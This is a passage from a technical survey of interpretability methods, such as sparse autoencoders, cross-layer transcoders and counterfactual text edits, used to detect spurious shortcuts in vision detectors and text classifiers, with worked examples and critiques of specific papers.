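If $z$ is 5 and the slope $\nabla f(h) \cdot d$ is 0.02, the score falls by about 0.1. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares such estimates with the measured effects of switching features off in language models.

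BlueGlass includes a tool for editing activations, so its developers could run this experiment. They would need boxes with a hand and no knife, where the "knife" score should fall if the hand is a shortcut. They would also need boxes with a knife and no hand, where the score should barely change. Dreyer and colleagues made a similar comparison with frisbees.

A context score might also miss a detector's reliance on hands. A hand holding a phone lies largely inside the phone's bounding box, so the score would count much of the hand's relevance as relevance on the phone.

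### When context is fair evidence

A high context score or a successful intervention doesn't show that a concept is spurious. People use context too, and *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* points out that context matters most when an object is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. If a small dark rectangle could be a phone or a wallet, a hand holding it up to an ear is a good reason to say "phone", but an empty hand in the same position is not.

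In that paper, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues aimed to recognise objects without their usual context while doing no worse when the context is present. This is a sensible standard for detectors because it lets context help with unclear objects without requiring it for clear ones. By this standard, YOLOv6 can reasonably use a person as evidence of a surfboard, but it is at fault when it misses a plainly visible board when no person is present. The opposite fault is to report an object because its context is present, as Grounding DINO may be doing with hands.

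In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) measured how often five modern detectors miss objects in unfamiliar surroundings. They cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell. The fall in false alarms is weak evidence about hands and knives, because the researchers chose backgrounds without any detectable objects.

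Zlotnikov and colleagues scored how typical each pairing of object and scene was by how much more often than chance the two occur together. All five detectors did best near the middle of this scale. The same pattern appeared in unedited photographs, so the pasting alone can't explain it. Compared with the middle fifth of pairings, average precision was 23 to 35 percent lower for the least typical fifth and 6 to 14 percent lower for the most typical fifth. The researchers suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns for familiar scenes and do worse when a scene only partly matches them.

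These misses are hard to study with relevance because the backward pass must start from the score of a proposed box. On the least typical backgrounds, the share of objects for which the detector proposed any well-placed box fell by 22.5 percent, while confidence in the remaining boxes fell by only about 3 percent. An auditor would have to explain the detection in the original photograph, note which background concepts contributed, and then remove them to see whether the detector still finds the object.

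Training on altered images can reduce a model's dependence on context. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty and colleagues (2019) found that a segmentation network relied heavily on cars to recognise sidewalks. Adding training images with objects removed improved results on unusual scenes without worsening them on ordinary ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 altered images, with changes such as swapped backgrounds or rotated objects. On ordinary photographs, it then missed 9 to 21 percent fewer objects, depending on the type of alteration, and its average precision rose by 1 to 3 percent. It may have found some of the additional objects only because it made more predictions, since their number rose by 22 to 36 percent.

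## Linked concepts in vision transformers

Dreyer and colleagues ran YOLOv6 on photographs, traced relevance for each one, and found that the detector used dogs to detect frisbees. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to read such links from a table of weights between concepts. They started from one concept, such as "hummingbird", and looked up which other concepts feed into it. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, their search linked graffiti to "freight car" and bird feeders to "hummingbird".

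### Imitating a layer with sparse features

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a vector, called a token. Many also have an extra token, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image for the final classification. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP both add their output to the token's vector, so every later layer can use it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

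A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that imitates a model's MLPs using features that people can interpret more easily. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for language models. A transcoder's features represent steps in a computation because it predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives.

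If $x^l$ is the input to the MLP in layer $l$, the transcoder computes

$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l} z^{l'} .$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}^l$ computes a value for each feature, and $\phi$ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each output layer. Training brings the prediction $\hat{y}^l$ close to the true output $y^l$ in all layers at once, while a sparsity penalty keeps most features at zero.

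Chen and colleagues trained transcoders on ImageNet pictures, with 6,144 features per layer and about 35 active at a time. Larger dictionaries with more active features reproduced the MLPs better, but each feature was less clearly about one thing, so the researchers chose a compromise. On a picture of a school bus, the features in a CLIP model ranged from "blue" and "grid" through wheels and windows to "school bus".

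### The weight between two concepts

The link from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the inner product of what $s$ writes and what $t$ reads:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l \in L_{st}} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle ,$$

where $L_{st}$ is the set of layers where $s$ can write before $t$ reads. Suppose $s$ writes $(1, 0)$ in one layer and $(0.5, 1)$ in the next, and $t$ reads along $(1, 0.5)$. What $s$ writes adds up to $(1.5, 1)$, and the weight is $1.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.0$. Each unit of activation in $s$ then adds 2.0 to the input of $t$.

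These weights stay fixed once the transcoder is trained, but many are meaningless. There are far more features than dimensions in the residual stream, so the features' vectors overlap. A feature for snow could have a large weight to a feature for toasters even if no picture contained both. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

To reduce it, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together:

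$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0)\; w_{s \to t} .$$

A raw weight of 2.0 with a co-activation of 0.01 becomes 0.02, while a raw weight of 0.5 with a co-activation of 0.2 becomes 0.1. The second link is a quarter as strong as the first before the reweighting and five times as strong after it.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting graph "input-invariant", but this is true only of the raw weights. The reweighted ones depend on co-activation rates measured on a dataset, and a different dataset would change them. Ameisen and colleagues used a similar correction that also accounts for how strongly the features are active. They found that many links with tiny raw weights ended up among the strongest, so the correction was doing more than removing interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives this dependence on the dataset as a reason not to treat such links as purely weight-based.

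The link weight also covers only the route in which $s$ writes to a token's vector and $t$ reads from the same token. A bird feeder usually occupies different patches from the bird, and a feeder concept on one patch can raise a hummingbird concept on another only through attention, which the formula omits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders reflect attention only indirectly.

### Removing the ten strongest concepts

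To test whether the networks depend on the links, Chen and colleagues picked 50 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, they took the ten upstream concepts with the strongest links, fixed each one at its average value, and measured accuracy on the validation images. They repeated this with the ten strongest concepts by raw weight, the ten strongest by co-activation alone, and randomly chosen concepts. They ran the test on CLIP, on DINO, which learned from images without labels, and on a supervised vision transformer.

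| Network | Nothing removed | Reweighted links | Raw weights | Co-activation alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Supervised | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

*Accuracy after removing concepts. A lower value means that the removed concepts mattered more.*

The reweighted links found the most important concepts in all three networks. The co-activation column is the most useful comparison, because concepts that are often active with the target are likely to matter somewhat anyway. Random concepts are easier to beat, because only about 35 of 6,144 features are active at a time. Most randomly drawn concepts would have been inactive on any given picture, and fixing them at their average would change little.

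It is therefore odd that random removal raised CLIP's accuracy by six points. If the researchers used all 50 validation images per class, they measured accuracy on 2,500 images, which is too many for sampling noise to explain the rise. The randomly chosen concepts may have included some that were hurting CLIP, but the researchers don't report how much the result varied between draws. The rise is small compared with CLIP's fall of 38 points. For DINO, though, the reweighted links beat the raw weights by only five points, so their advantage is uncertain. The researchers had also tuned the transcoder's settings on CLIP and reused them for DINO.

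### Searching for reliance without co-occurrence

The search for spurious correlations starts from a class, such as "hummingbird", and has two steps.

1. Find the target concept, which is the concept with the most influence on the score of the class.

2. Collect pictures of the class from ImageNet and two other datasets, LVIS and Visual Genome. Measure how often each earlier concept is active on the same picture as the target concept, and compare this with the strength of its link to the target.

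Chen and colleagues then sort the concepts into three kinds. They call a concept causal if it has a strong link and co-activates often. A concept that co-activates often but has a weak link is non-discriminative, meaning that the network doesn't rely on it, perhaps because many classes share it. A concept that has a strong link but rarely co-activates is spurious, since they reason that the network is relying on something that rarely appears with the class. They give no numerical cut-offs for "strong" or "rare".

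In the supervised transformer, the rule marked graffiti as spurious for "freight car" and bird feeders as spurious for "hummingbird". Results are shown only for these two classes, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) had already reported both findings. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different networks and methods. It doesn't show how often the rule is right, which would require running it on many classes and counting the correct and incorrect findings.

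The rule requires strong links with little co-activation, although link strength already includes co-activation. Both conditions can hold because the two co-activation rates come from different pictures. The rate in the link strength describes the data in general, while the rate in step 2 describes only pictures of the class, from three sources. If feeders accompany hummingbirds more often in ImageNet than elsewhere, the link can be strong while the rate in step 2 is lower. But ImageNet is also one of the three sources, so the two rates are not independent.

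A large raw weight can also make up for rarity. Suppose the hummingbird concept is active only on pictures of hummingbirds, and that these pictures are similar in both datasets. Then the link strength is proportional to the raw weight times the co-activation rate in step 2. With invented numbers:

| Concept | Raw weight | Co-activation on class pictures | Product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
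| Beak | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | causal |
| Feeder | 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | spurious |
| Leaves | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | non-discriminative |

The rule works here, but the reweighting makes rare shortcuts harder to find. A feeder that appeared in 1 percent of the pictures would need a raw weight of 60 to reach the same product.

Interference can also produce a large raw weight between concepts that rarely activate together. Reweighting eliminates pairs that never activate together, but a pair with a very large meaningless weight could survive if its concepts occasionally did. The removal test doesn't rule this out, because it used the ten strongest concepts regardless of how rare they were. A more direct test would be to ablate only the feeder concept and see whether the "hummingbird" score falls on pictures with feeders, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

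Even with perfect measurements, rarity is a poor definition of "spurious". Nearly all the surfboards in YOLOv6's training photographs appear with a person, so this rule would count a person concept with a strong link to "surfboard" as causal, even though a person isn't part of a surfboard. The rule can also label a legitimate concept spurious. Only some hummingbirds have a bright red throat, so a concept for red throats could be rare and strongly linked but still legitimate.

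### Whether the search is the first of its kind

Chen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to try to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. If this means that nobody has to name the feature in advance, earlier searches had already met that condition, including Spectral Relevance Analysis, which was published in 2019 and groups the heatmaps of a class.

Neuhaus and colleagues did the same for all of ImageNet. They multiplied each last-layer feature of a ResNet50 by its weight in the class score. Then, for each class, they ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, on the weighted features of the training images. A direction often corresponded to a small group of similar pictures. One hummingbird direction corresponded to feeders, which are visible in 15 percent of that class's training images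 and partly visible in another 15 percent.

For each class, a person looked at ten directions, each shown with its top five training images, heatmaps, and a synthetic image that strongly activated it. The person marked a direction as spurious if these consistently showed something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, they had 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

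They also had better evidence that the features could mislead a network. They found real pictures of feeders without hummingbirds that four ImageNet classifiers labeled "hummingbird". Some of these pictures showed bees on a feeder, so the feeder had led the classifiers to the wrong label even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

Chen and colleagues add a rule that sorts the candidates, where Neuhaus and colleagues needed a person's judgement. People still have to look at a feature's top images to learn that it stands for graffiti, as Chen and colleagues say in their limitations. Their claim holds only in the narrow sense that a formula determines what is spurious, and the surfboard example suggests that the formula's decisions shouldn't be final. A good test would be to run the rule on the same 233 classes and count how many of the 322 known features it finds.

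### Removing the background from Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues tested removal on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs most waterbirds with water and most landbirds with land. The classifier was a linear layer on top of a CLIP model. Instead of the fixed links, they used graphs made for individual pictures, in which the weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} ,$$

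the activation of $s$ times how much $t$ responds to it. They added up these weights over all tokens and kept the features and links with the most influence on the output.

They made one graph from training pictures with water in the background and another from training pictures with land. They reasoned that features in both graphs help identify the bird, while features in only one describe the background. They then fixed the background features at their average values and measured accuracy on two groups of pictures.

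| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 23 points, 11 more than with SpLiCE, an earlier method in which people chose the land concepts by hand. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell by 3 points.

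The random row shows why results for two groups are not enough. Removing random concepts made the classifier predict "landbird" more often, which helped one group and hurt the other. A removal that made it predict "waterbird" more often would do the reverse, which is the direction of the transcoder's result. Such a shift can't fully explain a result in which one group lost only 3 points and the other gained 23, but it would be most likely to hurt landbirds on water, a group the researchers don't report.

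Most training pictures with water also show waterbirds. Unless the researchers balanced the pictures, a feature for webbed feet could appear only in the water graph, and the procedure would remove it as background. The procedure also requires someone to sort the pictures by background first, so this experiment tests only the removal of a shortcut that someone has already discovered.

*Inside the Visual Mind*, an earlier paper from largely the same group, reports in its abstract that its method improved accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group by 48.2 percent. Chen and colleagues cite that paper but leave its method out of their comparison. If the 48.2 percent is a relative gain from the same starting accuracy of 0.48, the earlier method also reached about 0.71. If it means percentage points, the earlier method did much better.

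### When the transcoder differs from the network

All the links belong to the transcoder, so they describe the original network only as far as the transcoder imitates it correctly. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured how closely transcoders imitate the MLPs of CLIP models by replacing the MLPs with them. The transcoders' predicted outputs explained roughly 85 to 95 percent of the variance in the true outputs. On a hundred ImageNet classes, replacing every MLP for every token lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 71.6 percent. Replacing the MLPs for the CLS token alone gave an accuracy of 80.9 percent.

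The errors therefore build up mainly in the patches, which is a problem for a search meant to find feeders and graffiti. The transcoders in that study also had twice as many features per layer as those of Chen and colleagues, whose tests showed that smaller dictionaries reproduce the MLPs less well.

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a transcoder imitates the original MLP well. In one test by Chatzoudis and colleagues, on a different set of images, replacing the later MLPs with transcoders for the patch tokens raised accuracy from 61.7 to 63.2 percent. Perfect copies would have made the same mistakes as the originals, leaving accuracy unchanged. If a transcoder becomes more accurate by dropping a harmful shortcut, it is worse for an auditor than one that keeps the shortcut, because the shortcut would be missing from the links.

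For a single input, Ameisen and colleagues correct the difference by adding the transcoder's error back in at each layer, which makes the outputs match exactly. The fixed links can't include this correction because the error changes from one input to the next. Any concept that the transcoder failed to learn is missing from the fixed links.

A transcoder can reproduce every output and still have the wrong links. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a hand-built two-layer network that takes four inputs, $a$ to $d$. The first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second checks whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the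 final answer directly, so its links skipped the intermediate step.

The sparsity penalty encourages this because an active feature can write to another layer with little added penalty, whereas activating a second feature adds more. The penalty depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined together, so vectors of lengths 3 and 4 count as 5, not 7. In GPT-2 small, a language model, the researchers found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can write only to their own layer, showed no such imbalance, although the researchers also trained their layers jointly. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true links in GPT-2.

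Skipped steps would matter in the hummingbird example. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that feeders have parts that mimic flowers. The network may recognise the feeder's plastic flowers as flowers, and then use flowers as evidence of a hummingbird. If the transcoder linked "feeder" directly to "hummingbird", an auditor would correctly learn that feeders affect the class, but not that real flowers affect it by the same route. Removing the feeder concept would then not stop flowers from affecting the class.

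The links can still be good guides to where to look. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in a language model and compared the effects on later features with the influence their graphs had predicted. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, though those graphs were for single inputs and included attention. An auditor could make the same comparison for the fixed links in a vision transformer by switching off the feeder concept in the original network, which means subtracting only that concept's contribution from the true MLP outputs and leaving everything else unchanged. Switching it off in a network where the transcoder has replaced the MLPs would only test the transcoder against itself.

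## Shortcut features in text classifiers

A text classifier reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an auditor can mark the tokens on which a feature is active rather than regions of an image. The auditor can also read the documents where the feature is most active and compare how often each label occurs in documents with and without it. As with watermarks, the auditor needs a further experiment to find out whether the classifier uses the feature.

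### Tokens and documents in place of heatmaps

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that displays this information. The paper's example classifier sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. It represents each token by 768 numbers, which a sparse autoencoder rewrites as 6,144 features, with only eight active per token.

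For each feature, the tool shows snippets of text around the tokens with the highest activations. One feature responded to sports statistics, another to Nintendo consoles and another to hostages. The tool also compares the classifier's labels with the true ones for every article with at least one activating token. A user can then rank features by, for example, the share of their articles that are about science but were labeled business.

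Each token's vector also contains information from the rest of the article, so the marked token can activate a feature because of text elsewhere, including sentences that the snippet leaves out. Users who pasted a snippet back into the tool could therefore get different activations.

Top snippets can also make a feature look more specific than it is. One feature's highest activations were on the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones included the verb "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. SAEfarer counts an article if the feature is active in it at all, so its rankings treat strong and weak activations alike. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that the rankings are correlational and don't show that a concept affects predictions.

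### A word that the classifier doesn't use

A feature can correlate with both the labels and the predictions without the classifier using it. Take natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Hypotheses with negation words are often contradictions, probably because negating the premise is an easy way to write one. With invented numbers for 1,000 pairs:

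| Hypothesis | Pairs | Labelled "contradiction" | Predicted "contradiction" | Wrongly predicted "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "never" | 100 | 60 | 58 | 4 of 40 |
| Doesn't contain "never" | 900 | 300 | 330 | 60 of 600 |

The odds of a contradiction are 60 to 40 (1.5) in pairs with "never" and 300 to 600 (0.5) in pairs without it, so the odds ratio is 3. The predictions also correlate with the word, as the classifier labels 58 percent of pairs with "never" as contradictions and 37 percent of the rest.

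However, this classifier uses only the meaning. It recognises 90 percent of contradictions and wrongly flags 10 percent of other pairs, whether or not "never" appears. Its predictions correlate with "never" only because the labels do, but ranking words by their correlation with the predicted label could still put "never" near the top.

The last column is more informative. A classifier that treated "never" as a sign of contradiction would make this mistake more often when the word was present, but the rate is 10 percent in both rows.

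### From 625 candidate patterns to ten

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for such patterns and the test of whether a classifier uses them. They call a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ a data artifact when the attribute shifts the label's probability:

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y).$$

In the example, the probability of "contradiction" is 0.60 for pairs with "never" and 0.36 overall. This definition is broad enough to also cover the word "terrible" in negative film reviews, which is legitimate evidence.

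UNMASK's attributes are properties of the text that a line of code can check, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words. The method doesn't use the classifier's internal features, so it can't identify which units respond to a pattern.

The researchers took 5,000 training pairs from MNLI, a large inference dataset, and gave them to the language model GPT-4o without labels, in batches of 40. For each batch, they asked for up to five patterns, with code to detect each one. This produced 625 candidate patterns, of which 172 remained after the researchers merged duplicates and repaired or discarded faulty code.

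They then ran all 172 patterns on the data and tested each one against every label. To pass, a pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and statistical significance, both in the pairs used for discovery and in a held-out 30 percent. They ranked the patterns that passed by a mix of odds ratio, coverage and precision, and kept ten.

After searching many attributes at once, UNMASK conditions on one attribute at a time and compares the classifier's behaviour with and without that attribute. The first comparison is in the last column of the table above, and all ten MNLI patterns passed it.

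### Editing a pattern out of the text

For the causal test, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label without seeing the intended answer. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the edited version, the effect on the label associated with the pattern is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

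The researchers concluded that a classifier used a pattern if this probability fell by more than 3 points on average and the fall was statistically significant. They tested two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), after training them on MNLI.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT, in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
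| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. BERT may well use the pattern in the last row too, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee use. The fall of 7.4 points was not statistically significant, but it is almost as large as the one for negation in general. The test had only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation, and the researchers estimate that a test this small had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

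BERT and RoBERTa had learned from the same data, but removing three patterns that BERT used changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points.

The edits can also change more than the pattern. In a manual check of 50 MNLI edits, 45 clearly kept the label, while the other five softened the original, for example from "never" to "rarely". A good classifier should become less confident in "contradiction" after such a change. If one edit in ten lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 50 percentage points for this reason, the average would fall by 5 points without any shortcut. When an example contains several patterns, the edit removes them all, so the researchers treat $\Delta p$ as an upper bound on each pattern's own effect.

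The same procedure on film reviews serves as a control. The patterns it found were words such as "stupid" and "excellent", and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point on average, so rewriting a text doesn't always make BERT less confident.

The researchers conclude that BERT doesn't exploit these words, but their test doesn't establish this. A review was still negative after "stupid" was removed, so BERT could have relied on that word in the original review and on the remaining text in the edited one.

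### Identity words in online comments

UNMASK also searched CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with about 269,000 comments in the training set. Six of the ten patterns it selected contained words for religion, race or sexual orientation. The others included frequent use of "you" and insults such as "idiot".

Removing the patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Insults had the largest effect, but they are hard to call spurious in a test for toxicity. Identity words may also appear in the same comments as insults, so removing both can exaggerate the effect of the identity words. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT.

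The researchers then retrained BERT's last layer on data in which each pattern was equally common with both labels. They measured accuracy in 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The lowest group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, compared with 70.1 percent in earlier work that relied on people to label the identities. But with a different correction method, the lowest group accuracy was only 66.0 percent using UNMASK's patterns, compared with 69.3 percent using a simple list of insults.

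They also ran the discovery step on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers to prompts. In one part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). The paper describes such findings as known biases of reward models, models that score answers. But the researchers did not test a reward model here, so the results describe only the benchmark.

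### Professors, nurses and gender

Some shortcuts, such as a writing style, are hard to express as a line of code. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) searched a model's internal features instead, using Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled with profession and gender.

A linear classifier was trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn either profession or gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

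Next, the researchers estimated how switching off each sparse-autoencoder feature would affect the classifier. The quick estimate, activation times slope, described for Grounding DINO's hand unit can miss a feature whose effect levels off at high activations, because the slope there is close to zero. So they used the slopes at ten points between the feature's activation and zero.

They found 67 features with a large enough effect. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words the model made more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and set all 55 to zero. Some of these had promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

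| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

*Accuracy in percent on balanced test data. The gender column measures how well the answers predict gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives profession accuracy for the group with the lowest.*

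The retraining result is the most convincing. The researchers retrained the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, so it could have gone back to using gender if the remaining features had carried much information about it. But after retraining, its answers predicted gender barely better than chance.

Features were also much easier to work with than single neurons. The researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons, and even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 to remove, profession accuracy reached only 75.5 percent.

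Marks and colleagues say that their method can remove an unintended signal without anyone knowing in advance what it is. This experiment doesn't test that claim, because the people inspecting the features had set up the gender shortcut themselves. It also covers only two professions and one small model.

### What later benchmarks measure

Researchers have since turned the experiment into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) uses gender as the spurious signal in biographies and sentiment as the spurious signal in Amazon reviews. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the score as

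$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where the three accuracies are those after removing features, before removing them, and for a classifier trained on balanced data. For the result of Marks and colleagues before retraining, this gives $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86.

The benchmark doesn't test the hardest part of an audit, discovering that gender is the problem, because it uses a second classifier trained on the spurious label to choose which features to remove. A high score means that an autoencoder separates gender from profession well enough to remove gender and keep profession.

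Skipping the inspection matters less when comparing autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model instead of humans to filter features for interpretability. Scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81.

Scores also depend on the model and on how many features are active at once. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new way of training autoencoders consistently improved the score on Pythia-160M. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, the standard method did slightly better when few features were active, and the new method did better when many were.

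Autoencoders also miss part of what a model computes. The ones Marks and colleagues used left 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a person can't judge whether the unexplained part contains a shortcut. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) mapped the same profession classifier with autoencoders fine-tuned to capture rarer concepts, and its maps also have a separate kind of node for errors that affect the output.

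### Searching text for unexpected pairs

Sparse autoencoders can also search a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each document. They then looked for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

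$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)} .$$

The score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together. If two features each occur in 20 of 1,000 documents and share 16 of them, the score is about 0.89. The researchers kept only pairs whose written descriptions differed in meaning, to exclude obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

They tested the search by adding ten generated texts to 990 documents from the Pile, a large text collection. The added texts included Croatian with many emojis and baseball rules written in slang. The search found these combinations, but a language model that read the documents directly found them only when the documents were shuffled into certain orders.

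In 5,000 real comments from CivilComments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. UNMASK found much the same connection using a different method. In the Pile, question-and-answer features occurred together with software features, because much of the text comes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

These searches compare all pairs of features, about 1.9 billion for the 61,521 features with descriptions. The closest equivalent to the watermark search would be to fix one feature, such as offensive language, and rank all the others against it. A minimum number of documents is important in both cases, because two features active only on the same single document also score 1.

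The features belong to the model that reads the text, so the pairs show only what the data contain. Jiang and colleagues also report that a correlation affected a trained model. They searched the training data of Tulu-3, another language model, and found that maths prompts in a particular format led the model to write "I hope it is correct".

### Features on unfamiliar text

A feature that identifies a concept in one kind of text may fail in another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares linear classifiers trained on Gemma-2-9B's ordinary activations with linear classifiers trained on sparse-autoencoder features. It tests both kinds on eight datasets in which the test examples differ from the training examples, such as by being in a different language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The classifiers trained on features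 often did worse.

Part of the problem was irrelevant features. The eight features chosen to detect the phrase "living room", for example, included one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered test data by 0.024. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, it raised the AUC by 0.052.

For a third task, identifying politicians, the paper reports that the AUC rose by 0.077 but concludes that the classifier needed all eight features. That conclusion would make sense only if the AUC had fallen.

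The researchers used only one autoencoder in the comparison, which they chose because descriptions of its features already existed, so another might have done better. But they also tried autoencoder features on scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data, and found no consistent benefit either.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that an autoencoder's features depend on the data used to train it. It cites a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. It also warns that an autoencoder trained on text where gender and profession are correlated might learn a feature that links the two. Removing that feature might then fail to correct the bias in text where they aren't correlated.

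One reply is that prediction is the wrong test for sparse autoencoders. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. A feature that makes a poor classifier can still lead an auditor to an unexpected pattern, which the auditor can then check by other means. Jiang and colleagues recovered planted texts, which supports this use.

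Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without autoencoders could also identify spurious correlations. Jiang and colleagues compared their autoencoder-based search on real text with a simpler search that used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. The autoencoder's pairs generally did better than the topic model's when a language model checked them.

The profession experiment is also evidence that features can remain useful when the data distribution changes. Gender and profession coincided in the classifier's training data but not in the test data, and removing the gender features still worked. Before relying on a feature on other data, an auditor could measure its activations on texts where the two properties don't coincide, such as biographies of male nurses.

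## Whether people can spot an artifact from the explanations

In the last step of almost every search described so far, a person looks at reference samples, heatmaps or snippets of text and decides whether a concept is an artifact. In tests, how well people did this depended heavily on whether they knew what to look for.

### A black border and a yes-or-no question

Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures. For one copy, they put a black border around the training pictures of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border became a clue to the class. For the other, they put the border around every picture, which made it useless as a clue. They then explained both networks' predictions on bordered test pictures.

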